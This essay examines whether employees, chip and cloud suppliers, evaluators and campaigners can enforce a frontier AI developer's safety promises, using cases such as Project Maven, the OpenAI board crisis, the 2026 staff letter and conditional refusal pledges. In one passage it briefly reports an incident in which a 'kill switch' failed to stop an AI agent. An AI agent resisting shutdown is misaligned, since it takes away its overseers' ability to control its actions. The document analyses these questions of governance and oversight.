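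Staff and suppliers have one advantage over customers, because they can act before a release. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a secure lead and would gain $3bn by releasing its model three months early, without the safeguards it promised. Customers can only punish it afterwards, and it will ignore them if it expects to lose less than $3bn. But if the engineers who prepare the release refuse to work on it for those three months, the developer gains nothing, because the model comes out no sooner than if it had kept its promise. Their refusal works even if the developer expects not to need anyone's trust in five years, because it still needs engineers to prepare this release.

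Whether staff, suppliers or critics can hold a dominant AI developer to its safety commitments depends on how easily the developer can replace the group, how much the group relies on the developer, and whether its members can organise.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract run out. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

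Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in a 2020 paper on activism that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because companies wanted to hire far more of them than existed, and because they had enough shared values and professional ties to organise. Maven fits his argument well, although the contract was small for Google at the time, so the company lost little by giving it up.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The staff had won a promise that lasted more than six years, but they couldn't stop Google from withdrawing it. By then they also knew they could be fired for protesting, because Google had fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

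Google's staff kept their company out of Maven, but other contractors carried on with it. Staff at a dominant developer might achieve more, since no other company could do the work they refused.

### The weekend OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

In the most powerful staff action at an AI company so far, employees sought to reinstate a chief executive, not to enforce a safety commitment. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

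Conditions strongly favoured the staff. OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its workforce, and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so signing carried little risk. The demand was also simple enough for people to agree on over a weekend. Many employees had a financial reason to sign, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86bn and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company.

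OpenAI's board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, but in 2023 the staff overruled its decision to dismiss Altman. They had a financial interest in reversing the decision, and they were loyal to him. Whether or not the board was right, staff could do the same to directors who dismissed a chief executive for breaking a safety promise, so their power serves safety only if they want it to.

### A letter that chief executives could sign

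Staff at competing companies can also act together, at least to sign a statement. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

The signers of the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, some signers had quite different views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the wording because people could support preparing to intervene without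 agreeing that the time to do so had come.

OpenAI and Anthropic reacted warmly to the letter. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to such work and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Two months later Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and he and Altman promised to let in embedded evaluators. The letter may have made these steps easier, but the Hugging Face attack had become public in the same month and probably mattered at least as much.

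Amodei signed the letter, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's. They could comfortably sign because it asked the government to act and did not threaten the companies. None of the signers promised to stop work if the government ignored them. They also said that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

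The letter may be most valuable for creating what John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, called "common knowledge". An engineer who privately worries about the pace of research now knows that more than a thousand others are worried, and that those others know this too. People need this knowledge before they can risk acting together, but they also need to agree on what to do.

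### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead to. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His case illustrates how much publicity one researcher can get, but it is a poor example of staff enforcing a promise because he was not reporting a breach.

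Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. In his post, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Even so, no group of researchers publicly announced that it would stop work.

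David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* says he complained that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

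Robinson's regret resembles Hirschman's worry about exit, since OpenAI lost an internal critic and could fill his post with someone less critical. People who leave gain the freedom to speak, and their warnings may carry more weight because they gave something up. But a company can replace them over a few months, which it couldn't do if they all stopped work together.

### What shares do to staff

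Anthropic's employees hold $232bn of equity, an average of about $44m for each of the 5,300 people NPR counts, although early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with the average holding would lose $2.2m on paper. Few people would ignore that loss entirely, even if they joined the company because of its safety work.

Equity can also make it easier to leave. An employee who has sold $5m of shares can live without a salary, and so depends less on the company than a recent hire with a mortgage and no vested shares. Anthropic's staff could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) reports that the remaining shares are restricted for up to 180 days, or up to a year for founders and large holders. Staff may therefore be more willing to challenge the company in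 late 2027 than they are now, although some of those who care most may have sold their shares and left by then.

Some Anthropic employees also have a formal vote. thezvi describes a class of shares that lets them vote on certain special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that appoints most of the company's board. They could use this power to protect a safety commitment from a careless trust or to help the founders break one, but they can't use it to force a pause that the founders oppose.

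### When AI does the research

Belfield's argument depends on researchers being scarce, and AI systems now do part of their work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform, roughly six per employee.

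Suppose 30% of a company's researchers stop work and nobody covers for them. If AI can't do any of the work alone, the company loses 30% of its research. If AI can do 26% of the work alone, the loss is about 22%, and if it can do 90%, the loss is only 3%. Anthropic has not reached 90% yet, because the tasks that Claude leads still need a supervisor.

In the meantime, AI may give the remaining humans more power. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are often bad at judging their own productivity. But if it is even partly right, an engineer who stops work withholds far more output than one did in 2020. How much of that output the company loses depends on whether colleagues can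 take over the AI agents that engineer was running. They probably can if the company's research is limited by computing power, but not if it is short of people who know what to ask the agents for.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that people still matter a great deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But they also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

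So Belfield's argument probably still holds for the small number of people who make those contributions, but less and less for everyone else. A small group of people who know each other can agree on a refusal more easily than a large workforce can, but the company can also buy them off more easily. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, so staff may not have long to use this leverage.

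### Suppliers with a stake in the developer

Chip makers and cloud companies could stop a developer much faster than its staff could, but they have large commercial interests in its success. The table shows some of the commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus, reported by Reuters in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It also lists the suppliers' other interests, taken from later reports.

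| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to pay | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1bn by July 2033 | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
| Amazon | $110bn by April 2036 | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn by May 2033 | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn for leased equipment | Investor, and guarantor of some leases |
| xAI | Up to $84.5bn by 2029 | Rival developer |

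UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* shows that the totals have grown since. It also reports that if Anthropic stopped paying for one large set of equipment, Broadcom could owe as much as $43bn to the companies that financed it. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that the chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer companies can use them. A supplier this dependent on Anthropic has strong reasons to want it to keep growing.

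Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners agreed to buy another $26bn of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, according to ANI's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). These suppliers will lose money if Anthropic's value falls, but the shares carry no votes and so give them no formal say in its safety decisions.

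Anthropic can replace one supplier, but not cheaply. It uses four families of chips, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software that moves work between them, partly to make Anthropic less dependent on any one company. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to buy $5bn of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. Finanzen.at reports that this was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974m to a loss of $567m. If two large suppliers withdrew at once, Anthropic would probably have to stop some of its training.

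A supplier also needs the right to withdraw. According to Reuters, neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Broadcom therefore could not withdraw over a broken safety promise unless the contract counted that as a default. Suppliers could ask for such a clause in future contracts, and public descriptions of the existing contracts are too brief to show whether any already has one. The xAI deals are mostly cancellable with 90 days' notice, but xAI competes with Anthropic, so if it cancelled and cited safety, outsiders would have good reason to suspect another motive.

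TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could put pressure on an AI developer without coordinating with anyone else. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic listed its dependence on TSMC as a significant risk. But TSMC sells mainly to chip designers such as Nvidia, so to punish one AI developer it would have to control where those customers' chips ended up.

Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips, has shown little interest in pressing developers on safety. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He also said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", but he pointed to civil and criminal liability rather than any action by Nvidia.

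### When cloud companies have cut off customers

Cloud companies have withdrawn service over harm to third parties before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it had not removed posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google had dropped Parler's app in the previous two days. Parler was offline for about a month. Parler was a small customer that Amazon could easily afford to lose, and the three companies acted after an event that had shocked the country.

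Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to switch off some of its services to an Israeli military unit is closer to a collective sanction, because journalists, staff and a supplier all contributed. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's own staff had been protesting against its work for the Israeli military for months. Microsoft reviewed the evidence before acting, and it had a written rule to enforce, since its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

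But Microsoft gave up only a small part of one contract and kept most of its business with the Israeli military. It had fired several of the protesters the month before. A cloud company that cut off a dominant AI developer could lose more than $10bn a year and access to a model that its customers want. If computing power was scarce, it might soon make up the lost income by selling the capacity to someone else, but it would still have trouble replacing the model.

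### Critics who need the company's goodwill

METR could publish the highest-level conclusions of its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it described what was missing where it could. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a serious reason, but an evaluator in METR's position can do little except complain or leave if it disagrees with a redaction. If it leaves, the public learns less and the company can invite a more accommodating evaluator.

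Evaluators could prevent this by agreeing on minimum terms, such as the right to disclose every redaction. Only a few organisations have the skills and reputation to assess a frontier model, so a developer that refused the terms would struggle to find a credible replacement. The agreements signed in autumn 2026 differ a lot, which suggests that each evaluator negotiated separately.

Campaigners may depend on developers in less visible ways. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has claimed that some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but did not sign because they feared losing relationships or funding. No one has verified this, and groups staying quiet out of fear are unlikely to confirm it. Hendrycks's organisation published the statement, so he has a reason to explain away missing signatures. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

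The fear would still be reasonable, because campaigners can see who next year's donors might be without anyone threatening them. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity. If they gave away 5% of their $232bn, charities would receive more than $11bn, and AI safety groups could expect a good part of it.

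### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Some organisations have targeted their critics directly. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about California's SB 53.

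Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. It is reasonable to ask who funds a group that intervenes in a lawsuit, but that concern doesn't explain very well why OpenAI wanted messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

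Encode kept speaking out after the subpoenas, and less than a year later it helped organise the staff letter on pacing, which OpenAI's chief scientist signed. But a small group that is subpoenaed has to pay for lawyers even if it did nothing wrong, so others may decide that criticism isn't worth the risk.

X had more success against its advertisers. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, claiming they had organised an illegal boycott. The companies belonged to an alliance that set standards for what content brands should avoid advertising beside. The federation closed the alliance two days later, before any court had ruled on X's claim, saying the accusations had drained its resources.

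American competition law can prohibit companies from jointly refusing to deal with another company, including an AI developer. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of shops in Mississippi as political speech, but in 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused court work to get higher fees. Cloud companies that jointly cut off Anthropic would have a weak defence, since most of them sell competing models and would profit from the boycott. Banks or hospitals acting as customers might have a better one, but they would need good legal advice before they started.

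### What a working sanction would need

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 of how hard it is to predict collective action. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot whatever the others do, one will join once one other person has started, one needs two others to have started, and so on up to one who needs 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other now needs two, the first person riots alone, although the two crowds have almost the same opinions.

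The absence of a staff revolt over safety is therefore weak evidence that few people would join one. One remedy is to let people commit on condition that others do. Suppose 50 hard-to-replace engineers each sign a pledge to refuse work on any release that breaks the company's promise about cyberattack safeguards. A lawyer keeps the names secret, and the pledge takes effect only when 40 have signed. Nobody has to act first, and the company can't single out the early signers because it doesn't know who they are.

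The pledge would have to quote the promise as worded on a particular date, so the company couldn't avoid it by rewriting it later. Someone the engineers trust, preferably an embedded evaluator with the right to publish, would decide whether the safeguards had passed. The engineers would return to work as soon as the safeguards passed, so the company would know exactly how to end the refusal.

Engineers would also need money to replace lost pay, and legal help if the company sued or dismissed them. Wealthy former employees could provide both. Each supplier could strengthen the pledge by independently writing the same condition into its next contract, which would probably carry less legal risk than a joint boycott.

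The pledge could still fail if the company persuaded the evaluator's critics that the test was unfair, offered 20 of the signers very large sums, or found that its AI systems could prepare the release without the signers. Staff could also use a similar pledge to protect the value of their shares from a cautious board, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

If a developer held back a ready and profitable model because its staff or suppliers had jointly refused to help release it, even though they stood to lose money by refusing, that would clearly show that a collective sanction exists. The evidence would be stronger if no government had threatened to step in and no rival was close behind. An announced refusal that failed would also be informative, because outsiders could see whether the signers had given in or the company had managed without them.
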